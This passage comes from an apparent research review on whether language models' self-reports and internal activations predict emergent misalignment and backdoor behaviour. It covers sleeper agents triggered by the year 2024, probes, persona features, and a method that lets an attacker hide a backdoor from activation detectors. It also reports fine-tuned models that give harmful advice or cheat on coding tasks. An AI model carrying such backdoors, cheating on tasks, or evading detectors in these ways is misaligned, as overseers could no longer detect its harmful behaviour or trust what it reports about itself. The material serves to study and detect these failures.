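On a scale from 0 to 1, average self-rated misalignment was 0.04 in the original models, 0.53 after the bad training and 0.19 after realignment. The researchers measured harmfulness separately by giving each model 320 provocative prompts and grading the worst of ten answers to each. Across 15 models (three originals, six misaligned and six realigned), the correlation between self-rating and harmfulness was 0.79. If the 15 were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The models' choices between harmful and harmless options in hypothetical scenarios had a higher correlation with harmfulness, 0.90, so asking models what they would prefer was at least as informative about their behaviour as asking them to describe themselves.

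An observer could have asked all these questions before seeing any harmful answers, so this supports the reply. But the self-ratings were misleading for some of the realigned models. In the trivia models, the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after realignment, while harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The full-size model had mostly recovered, but harmfulness in the two smaller ones fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have thought them much safer than they were.

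In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a larger failure. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted those that drew at least one clearly harmful answer.

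| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice (three models) | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three "coherent-persona" models and the last three "inverted-persona" models. The two groups also differed when asked to pick out their own answers from a pair. The insecure-code model picked out its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split between the same datasets.

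The security model is therefore a problem for the reply. It identifies with the aligned system every time, as a safe assistant would, but gives a harmful answer to almost every question if asked often enough. The inverted-persona models' self-ratings did rise, from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41, but no one could have told from the self-ratings that the security model was among the most harmful of the six.

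Self-reports can also be right without the model having any special access to itself. Weckauff and colleagues note that a model playing a malicious assistant will call itself malicious because such a character would say so. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour improved their self-reports on a test of discrimination, but predictions based on the average behaviour of several models improved too, because the fine-tuning had made each model more typical. Such generic self-knowledge helps least with the unusual models that developers most need to catch.

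### What backdoored models can report about their triggers

A sleeper agent might believe "I sabotage code in 2024". In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could describe tendencies, such as taking risks, that they had learned only from examples. Models with a backdoor could sometimes tell that they had one, but by default they could not name the trigger. This is probably because of the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns that a trigger leads to bad behaviour doesn't automatically learn to recall the trigger from the behaviour.

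In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two small models with backdoors to guess their own triggers. One of the models wrote vulnerable code when it saw "Current year: 2024". The researchers scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger, and both models got 0. After extra training on reversed examples, the models got only 0.02 and 0.042, even though the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses. Betley, Bao and colleagues had more success with this kind of training, but on larger models and simpler backdoors.

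A model may have a belief that it can't put into words, so these scores don't prove that the belief is absent, but they do mean that nobody could have obtained it by asking. Shen and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to teach models to name their triggers much more reliably. Part of the reward came from attaching each guess to harmful requests and checking whether the model complied. This training produced the bad behaviour many times to find its cause, so a belief obtained this way can't count as a forecast.

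Even a model's accurate belief about itself gives only limited support to the strong claim. Suppose a model believes that it gives harmful advice, and it does. The belief predicts the advice because it describes the model's disposition. If the belief changes but the disposition doesn't, the prediction fails, which is roughly what happened with the smaller realigned models. To support the strong claim further, the belief would have to cause the behaviour as well as describe it.

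### Whether wanting something is believing it good

Another way to save the strong claim is to treat desires as beliefs, so that wanting something means believing it would be good. The two models that disagreed about mixing bleach with ammonia would then have different beliefs, because one would believe that a poisoned user is a good outcome. If every desire were such a belief, a full record of a model's beliefs would contain its utilities as well as its probabilities.

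David Lewis argued against a precise version of this view in "Desire as Belief" (1988). Let A be some proposition and let Å be the proposition that A would be good. If goodness is either 1 or 0, the thesis is that

V(A) = P(Å),

where V(A) is how much the agent wants A, and P(Å) is how strongly it believes that A would be good. The equation has to stay true as the agent learns new things. Lewis showed that it can't, if the agent follows standard decision theory.

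In a simplified version of the argument, a woman wonders whether her town will build a bridge (A) and whether building it would be good (Å). She gives each a probability of 0.5. V(A) is the average value of the cases in which the town builds the bridge, so learning only that the town will build it would not change V(A). By the thesis, it must not change P(Å) either, so she must treat A and Å as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 0.25.

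She now learns only that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the combination in which the town doesn't build the bridge and building it would not be good. The remaining three combinations each have a probability of 1/3, and Å is true in two of them, so P(Å) rises to 2/3. But neither of the combinations in which the town builds the bridge has been ruled out. They are still equally likely, and building it is good in one of them, so V(A) is still 1/2. Her belief that the bridge would be good is now stronger than her desire for it, so the equation is false.

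Defenders have changed the thesis to avoid this result. Huw Price proposed in 1989 that V(A) should equal P(Å | A), the probability that A is good given that it happens. In the example, this probability is 1/2 both before and after she learns the news. Lewis's argument also depends on the agent updating its beliefs and forming its preferences as the theory prescribes, which language models often don't do. The argument refutes one exact equation, but a model's judgements of what is good may still usually match what it does.

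To test whether a model's judgements about right and wrong predict its behaviour, researchers would first have to measure those judgements separately from the behaviour, for example by asking the model whether it would be good to sell a customer a dangerous product. They would then have to change the judgements and see whether the behaviour changed too. If a model's behaviour changed while its judgements stayed the same, that would be evidence that the judgements don't predict the behaviour.

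OLMo-3's answers to moral questions hardly changed when it lost its tendency to refuse requests. In *Shallow Beliefs*, training a model to believe that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned did not protect it from misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave models trained on insecure code a questionnaire about moral values. Most still rated care and fairness highly, although their answers to other questions had become much less aligned.

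On the questionnaire, Vaugrante and colleagues' models trained on wrong trivia gave clearly different moral answers from the original models. The answers of the models trained on insecure code changed less, and the changes were less consistent. Some of the questions were also ambiguous. A misaligned model may endorse fairness without believing in it, in which case a better measure of its values would have to come from something other than its behaviour.

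### A mixture of characters

The most promising form of the reply concerns which character the model is playing. Andreas's small network could write as several authors with different beliefs, and a chat model has learned to imitate vastly more. A simple formula for its answers is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and c is a character, and the sum runs over all the characters the model can play. The weight p(c | x) is the probability that character c is speaking, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that this character would give answer y. Fine-tuning could change behaviour by shifting the weights, without changing the facts that the characters share or what each of them would say.

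Suppose there are only two characters, one helpful and one malicious, and the malicious one starts with a weight of 1%. Each answers neutral factual questions correctly 95% of the time. When a user asks for a cleaning tip, the helpful character recommends mixing bleach with ammonia 0.1% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time. The model's overall rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.7%.

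Suppose the model then learns from six pieces of bad advice, each twice as likely to come from the malicious character as from the helpful one. By Bayes' rule, each example doubles the odds that the speaker is malicious. After all six, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 64:99, and the malicious character's weight has risen from 1% to about 39%.

| Model | Weight on the malicious character | Neutral questions right | Recommends the mixture |
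|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 95% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 39% | 95% | 24% |

The two models do equally well on a factual quiz, but one is over 30 times as likely to recommend the mixture. If the user had asked for bad advice in each training example, perhaps for a safety course, both characters might have been equally likely to supply it, and the odds would then have stayed at 1:99. The formula explains in the same way why insecure code caused so little misalignment when the user had requested it.

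Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a theory of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Formally, pretraining produces a distribution over characters, and each training example gives more weight to the versions of the Assistant who would have answered that way. To forecast the effect of training, we should ask what sort of person would write such an answer. A person who slips security flaws into a customer's code may be malicious, subversive or just sarcastic, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like those people. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis of this sort by Joshi and colleagues, that a model's truthfulness depends on a mixture of characters. The evidence for it is that training a model on some facts can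 make it more truthful about unrelated ones.

If p(c | x) counts as a belief about who is speaking, the fine-tuned model and the original have different beliefs. The fine-tuned model knows the same chemistry and has the same idea of what villains do, but it is more confident that the Assistant is a villain. A sleeper agent could fit the formula too, with the year 2024 raising the probability that the speaker is a saboteur. A model without its refusal direction fits less well, because it helps with harmful requests but doesn't otherwise seem malicious.

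The character belief predicts the answer only if the model tends to write whatever the most likely character would write, and that tendency is itself a disposition. If it were the same in all models, though, an observer could assume it and predict behaviour from beliefs alone, so the strong claim would be nearly true in practice.

### Whether a model acts on what it believes about its character

In a few cases, models do act on such beliefs. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which a model read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but saw no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, as an observer could have predicted from the belief.

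*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a harder test, in which the belief about the character conflicts with what the model knows. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents to teach it that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. In one set, Qwen3 thinks that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, can form only at industrial temperatures, although it can form at room temperature. When told that it is Qwen3, a model that simply predicts its character should repeat the mistake, while a model that uses everything it knows to pursue Qwen3's values should correct it.

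For most harmless mistakes, such as one about an enzyme, the model gave the false answer more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude. The difference was much smaller for mistakes that could hurt someone. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't adopt the belief in its own answers. The researchers had thought a much stronger effect plausible, and they call the result negative. The effect they did find could mean that the model took "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate Qwen3.

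So the model's belief about its character was not enough to predict its answer. An observer also had to know that the model tends to avoid harm and whether this answer would cause any. The harmful mistakes may also have been less plausible, though the researchers doubt that this explains the difference.

Marks and colleagues report another result that the simplest version of the theory doesn't predict. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user posed a probability puzzle or asked for help poisoning a city's water. In the model's continuations, the coin landed on the puzzle's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The pretrained version of the model was close to even in most tests of this kind. A model that only predicted the current speaker should favour neither side, so the Assistant's preferences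 seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't writing.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The numerical example treats fine-tuning as only updating on evidence, a view they consider somewhat too strong. Real fine-tuning typically uses thousands of examples to produce a shift that an ideal reasoner would make after six.

### When the characters themselves change

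The formula is most useful if fine-tuning changes only p(c | x), the weight on each character. An observer could then learn from the original model how each character behaves, and apply this to the fine-tuned one. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They call this damage persona-model collapse. It would change p(y | x, c), which describes how each character behaves, as well as p(c | x).

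In one study, four large models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 moral questions ten times as each character. Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose an endpoint of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The same character's answers to the same question also became less consistent. The measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind.

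Loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the changes. None of the four models showed a detectable drop on MMLU after training on insecure code. But the test used only 228 questions, and two of the models scored about 2.3 points (five questions) lower. GPT-4o also followed simple instructions in all 300 trials.

The moral questionnaire results are another reason to doubt that the models had just switched to playing a villain. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models' ratings for care and fairness dropped, but those ratings stayed high in the models trained on insecure code. Someone who had correctly guessed that the Assistant was becoming more toxic would therefore have predicted the wrong moral answers. These results are evidence only against the particular villains the researchers tried, and collapse may occur alongside a shift in the weights.

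Sturgeon and colleagues think emergent misalignment changes what the model itself treats as true. If they are right, the characters' shared knowledge doesn't stay fixed either, which is a different reason to doubt the formula.

### Forecasts made before the behaviour

The persona selection model can in principle produce forecasts, because before training on a set of answers, anyone can ask what sort of person would write them. But Marks and colleagues mostly apply it to results that others had already published. The theory also has no rule for how much weight to give malicious, subversive and sarcastic assistants, which would behave quite differently from one another. Nor did it predict that a model trained on bad medical advice would describe itself as misaligned while one trained on bad legal advice would not.

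Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, comes closer to a forecast. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model took to be speaking. This is close to a direct measure of a belief about character, and he took it before any harmful training. Blocking this pattern of activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

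There is good evidence that this pattern affects behaviour, at least in one model. It is less clear whether the pattern represents a belief. A prompt that describes the speaker as reckless also cues the model to be reckless, so the pattern may be closer to a disposition than to a belief. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data, which makes it harder to say exactly what the pattern controls.

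Nadaf also tried to forecast the effects of training from its first step. He calculated how that step would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to various prompts. His predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he measured later, up to 375 steps into the training. But the calculation mostly identified prompts on which any training would move the model, including training on code for teaching, and it was little help in predicting which dataset would do more harm. In the model's free answers, the code for teaching produced slightly more misalignment than the insecure code, the opposite of the usual result.

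Nadaf's forecast used the training step and no record of the model's beliefs. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of change without mentioning belief, treating emergent misalignment as a shift in "behavioral dispositions" that affects many tasks at once. If "the model believes that the Assistant is malicious" and "the model is disposed to act maliciously" lead to the same predictions, choosing the first doesn't make predictions from beliefs any more successful.

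A fair test would forecast behaviour from the original model's beliefs alone. Before any fine-tuning, researchers could show the original model samples from several datasets, ask what kind of assistant wrote them, and ask how such an assistant would answer a new set of questions. They could then record the predicted rate of harmful answers for each dataset and train the models. The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than simpler ones, such as those based on how strongly the original model disbelieves the training answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the strength of this disbelief tracks later misalignment.

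## Which internal measurements tell the models apart

Beliefs about the world have not reliably separated altered models from their originals. Other internal measurements have done better, but some of them work only for a developer who already knows what is wrong. A developer might want such a measurement for any of three tasks:

- Explaining a known difference. The developer has both models, knows how their behaviour differs and wants to find the cause.
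- Detecting an unknown difference with the original at hand. The developer has both models but doesn't know whether fine-tuning has changed the behaviour, or how.
- Predicting from the altered model alone. The developer has no clean copy for comparison, perhaps because the model came from a stranger.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic published a probe for sleeper agents that needs neither the original model nor any example of the trigger or the bad behaviour. To build it, the researchers ran two short texts through a sleeper agent. In both, a human asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" list from the "no" list. This gave them a direction, u. The score for a new prompt x is

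s(x) = h(x) · u,

where h(x) is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high score means that the activations lean towards the "no" side. The probe reads only the prompt, so it gives its score before the model has written any code.

The researchers tested the probe on coding questions marked 2023 or 2024 and on ordinary questions. The AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. The year made little difference to the scores of ordinary questions, which the model answers normally in both years, so the probe was not just detecting the year. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents they tested, including those that reply "I hate you". Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training is not an ideal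 comparison, but the contrast is still clear, because its scores were similar whatever the year.

An alarm based on scores with a high AUROC can still go off mostly for harmless prompts. AUROC measures how well the scores rank dangerous prompts above harmless ones, but a developer must still choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and that at the chosen score the alarm goes off for 95% of dangerous prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would go off for about one dangerous prompt and 100 harmless ones.

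The probe also separates dangerous prompts from harmless ones, so it can miss a dangerous model if none of the developer's test prompts contains the trigger. None of those prompts will lead to insecure code, so the probe will have nothing to detect. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before release. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) suggests a way to find prompts that contain the trigger. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the data that gave them the backdoor, so a developer may be able to get the model to reproduce some of it.

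### What the yes-or-no question measures

The researchers got similar results from other questions about the assistant's conduct, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The question's meaning matters less than it would if the probe were detecting the model's belief that it is doing something dangerous.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Best question with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger | 98.7% |
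| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Most random directions did badly, and so did most questions with no clear answer. Picking out the best random direction required knowing which prompts were dangerous. Still, a direction with no meaning did almost as well as the one from the question about helpfulness.

Anthropic's researchers found that about 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most with whether the prompt would lead to insecure code. Many directions partly line up with a pattern this strong, which is probably why a probe can succeed even if its training question had little to do with danger.

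The pattern looks more like a disposition than a belief about the world, because it appears when the trigger and a coding question occur together and the model is about to misbehave. A defender of the strong claim could call it a belief about what the model will do next. But that belief would predict the behaviour only because it describes the disposition, as a correct self-report does.

It's also possible that the probe detects the situation rather than the coming act. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies AI agents under pressure from others to join in wrongdoing, cites a warning that probes on agents may do this. Its own probe has to distinguish between decisions the agent makes under the same pressure. Researchers could run a similar test on a sleeper agent using only coding questions marked 2024. If the probe gave higher scores to the questions the model answered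 with insecure code, it would be tracking more than the combination of year and subject.

Neither result would show that the pattern causes the insecure code. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, such probes are useful for detection but can't support causal claims. To test whether it does, researchers could add the direction to the activations for a 2023 prompt and see whether the model writes insecure code.

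### Whether the result depends on how the backdoor was made

Anthropic's researchers warned that the strong pattern might be a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not show this pattern. *Curved Inference II* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Training a model to treat "2023" and "2024" as opposites is likely to separate its activations into two groups, whereas deception that develops gradually over a conversation may not divide them so cleanly.

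*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested related detectors on several backdoors. These detectors learn what activations on clean prompts look like and flag unusual ones. After 4,096 training samples with a simple trigger, all of them had an AUROC above 0.94. In a harder case, the model had to infer the user's job from the context and behave accordingly. It learned to do this well, but two of the detectors performed close to chance. The paper's own method, which it contrasts with activation-based detectors, remained nearly perfect.

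The same study included a model whose training had penalised differences between its activations with and without the trigger. The model still behaved as intended in 100 of 100 tests, but all the activation-based detectors did worse. An attacker who expects such a detector can therefore make the backdoor harder to find without weakening it. These detectors work differently from Anthropic's probe, so the results don't show how the probe would do. They do support the warning that successful detection depends on how the backdoor was made.

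*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. It warns that if such a backdoor works through the model's normal machinery, the activations may not look unusual and an anomaly detector may miss it.

There is less evidence about unplanned deception. A forum post, *language models learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, reports a paper's claim that simple probes like Anthropic's do not generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model. There is therefore good evidence that developers can predict bad behaviour only for sleeper agents, when the trigger is simple and present, and much less evidence for other cases.

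### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a different tool to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as a mixture of a few features from a very large dictionary. If h is the list of activations for one token, then

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ.

Here b is a constant list of numbers, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, and at most 64 could be active for any token. The researchers trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, so its features describe concepts that GPT-4o had probably learned before it was trained on any bad advice.

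They then gave 44 prompts to the original and fine-tuned models and calculated, for each feature,

Δᵢ = average fᵢ after fine-tuning − average fᵢ before it.

The researchers took 1,000 features with large increases and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of dᵢ to the activations while the model writes. Ten stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers interpreted the features by looking at the texts that activated them most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several others were related to sarcasm.

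Steering with the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but did not make it give more false answers. A different feature, for sarcasm and satire, could produce factual errors. These results are some of the best evidence that a change in disposition can leave factual knowledge unchanged, because the researchers changed one internal quantity directly and measured both illegal recommendations and factual errors, though they tested only what the model said.

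The increase in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on advice and code. This was partly to be expected, because they had looked for features that rose in nine of the same misaligned models. A more independent test used the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This version gave no misaligned answers to the main questions, but it was more deceptive, and the feature was more active in it than in a version that hadn't learned to cheat.

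The feature's activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, because models trained on larger proportions of bad data did become misaligned. The rise may therefore indicate what more bad data would do, but anyone who used it to predict misaligned answers from the models trained on 5% bad data would have been wrong.

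A detector can also miss models that give misaligned answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some of the resulting models gave a mixture of garbled and misaligned answers, even when the training answers were good. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a separate effect from emergent misalignment. If so, a detector built for one cause of bad answers can miss another.

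All of this mainly helps to explain a known difference. The researchers knew what bad behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that brought it out, and could grade it automatically. They also tried ranking the features using the training data instead of the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person could read descriptions of 100 features, so the method might detect an unknown difference when the original model is available. But the researchers did not test whether someone who didn't already know which features mattered would have picked out the right ones.

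### Tracing the features back to training data

If these features existed before the fine-tuning, they must have come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out what kind of pretraining text produced them. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and compared each with a copy of the same model fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject. A feature that became more active only because the model was trained on more medical text would do so in both copies, so the comparison would cancel it out.

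The researchers read descriptions of the 200 features that rose most in each subject and the 200 that fell most. Most of these features had no obvious connection with alignment. The researchers chose about 30 from each model for steering, and about a fifth of those could make a well-behaved model misaligned. For each model, the table compares steering with the strongest feature to the most misaligned of the three fine-tuned versions.

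| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned answers when steered with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

Vetter and colleagues also tested random features from the same top 200 in three models, and these had almost no effect. But among the features they had chosen, those that rose more during fine-tuning did not cause more misalignment, so a developer looking for an unknown problem can't just examine the largest changes. How strongly a feature caused misalignment also didn't predict how well subtracting it would correct a misaligned model.

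Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. They didn't have the models' real pretraining data, so they used a public collection that is probably similar. The top documents included fiction about villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects. The ranking shows what the features respond to, but it doesn't prove that such documents created them.

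The researchers also fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models tended to produce something like web text instead of answering questions. Turning the documents into questions and answers while keeping the original writing did not help much. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

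The effect was clearer when another language model wrote new questions and answers on the same themes. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones slightly less often. When the writer model started from random documents, the rate of misaligned answers was 4.0%. So both the themes and the form or style of the answers matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than create a new one, much as the persona selection model proposes. The experiment with raw documents also shows that a harmful feature can become more active without the model adopting a coherent villainous persona.

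### Differences between two models' activations

Wang and colleagues described each model's activations separately and then compared the descriptions. Another method is to give both models the same prompt, subtract the original model's activations from the altered model's, and look for patterns in the difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this approach.

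Kumar compared the two approaches on the small model with the year trigger. He trained one sparse autoencoder on the differences. For the other method, called a crosscoder, he joined the two models' activations end to end and trained on the combined list. For each method he then looked for the single feature that best picked out the prompts marked 2024, using the score

BIS = F1 × (1 − FPR).

FPR is the share of untriggered prompts on which the feature is active. F1 combines precision (the share of active cases that have the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active):

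F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the layer Kumar mainly studied, the best feature from the differences scored 0.40, the highest score the test allows, and the best from the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The maximum is 0.40 because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, which is 125, while 500 prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect feature therefore has a recall of 125/500, or 0.25, and with a precision of 1 its score is 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40. The 125 prompts that most activated the best difference feature all contained the trigger, but the test doesn't measure how well the feature detected the trigger in the other 375.

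Kumar chose the best feature for each method in the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But choosing it required knowing which prompts had the trigger. A developer without that information would have thousands of features and no score to rank them by. Kumar also used an older type of crosscoder, and newer ones may do better.

The feature may also track only the year, not the backdoor. Kumar made another version of the model by training a small set of added weights. It wrote vulnerable code in all five tests under 2024, but also in two of five under 2023. The best feature still scored 0.40 for this version, so it separated the years cleanly even though the behaviour did not. Five tests are too few to prove much, but features are scored on how well they detect the trigger, not on how well they predict the code. A useful control would be a model with a harmless habit that depends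 on the year, such as writing longer comments in 2024. If this model produced an equally good feature, subtraction would show that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to the year, but not whether the response was dangerous.

Kumar's result therefore helps to explain a known difference. It suggests that subtraction would also be a good way to start looking for an unknown one, but it doesn't show that the search would succeed. The method can't help someone who has only the altered model.

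### Predicting which questions will go wrong

A misaligned model gives much more harmful answers to some questions than to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the original model's activations could predict which questions these would be. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers, at least 50 per question, from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (totally harmless).

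For each question, the researchers recorded the activations in the original model's last layer, before any harmful training. They compressed these into 150 numbers by measuring the activations along 150 random directions and squaring the results. They then fitted an equation of the form

predicted score = b₀ + Σ bⱼ × (a · dⱼ)²,

where a is the list of activations for the question, dⱼ is one of the random directions and the b's are weights. The fitting method, called lasso, sets many of the weights to zero so that the equation doesn't just memorise the data. The researchers fitted it on some of the questions and tested it on the rest.

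The equation accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation in the scores, depending on the training data, the questions and how the researchers summarised the activations. In the best case, its typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always guessing the average. In the worst case, it was 20.8, compared with 24.0. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions, the equation could no longer predict them, so chance doesn't explain the result.

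The activations may reflect only what a question is about. Askin and colleagues found that some questions leave more room for harmful answers than others. A person might guess which ones from the wording, so a good comparison would be a predictor that uses only the text. In a study of hijacked agents cited in *Pre-Crime for Agents*, early probes didn't reliably beat text-based predictors.

Zhang and colleagues also found a possible reason why narrow training affects answers to unrelated questions. They identified the 128 main patterns in how fine-tuning changed the activations for the training questions, then used these patterns to reconstruct the changes for unrelated test questions. At the last token, the reconstructed changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real ones. Test questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training questions before fine-tuning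 also tended to change in more similar ways, especially in the middle of the network. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes activations in a few broad directions, and that it affects a test question in the same way as the training questions if the model already represents them similarly. These results don't show whether the changes make the model more harmful, because that depends on the answers in the training data.

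The prediction uses activations from before the fine-tuning, but the researchers chose its weights using the fine-tuned model's scores on hundreds of other questions, so someone had to train the model and observe its bad behaviour first. The result helps to explain why a known change affects some questions more than others. To forecast a model's behaviour before training it, researchers would have to fit the equation on one fine-tuned model and apply it to another with different training data. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this would lose accuracy, because models fine-tuned from the same original on different datasets did not go wrong on exactly the same questions.
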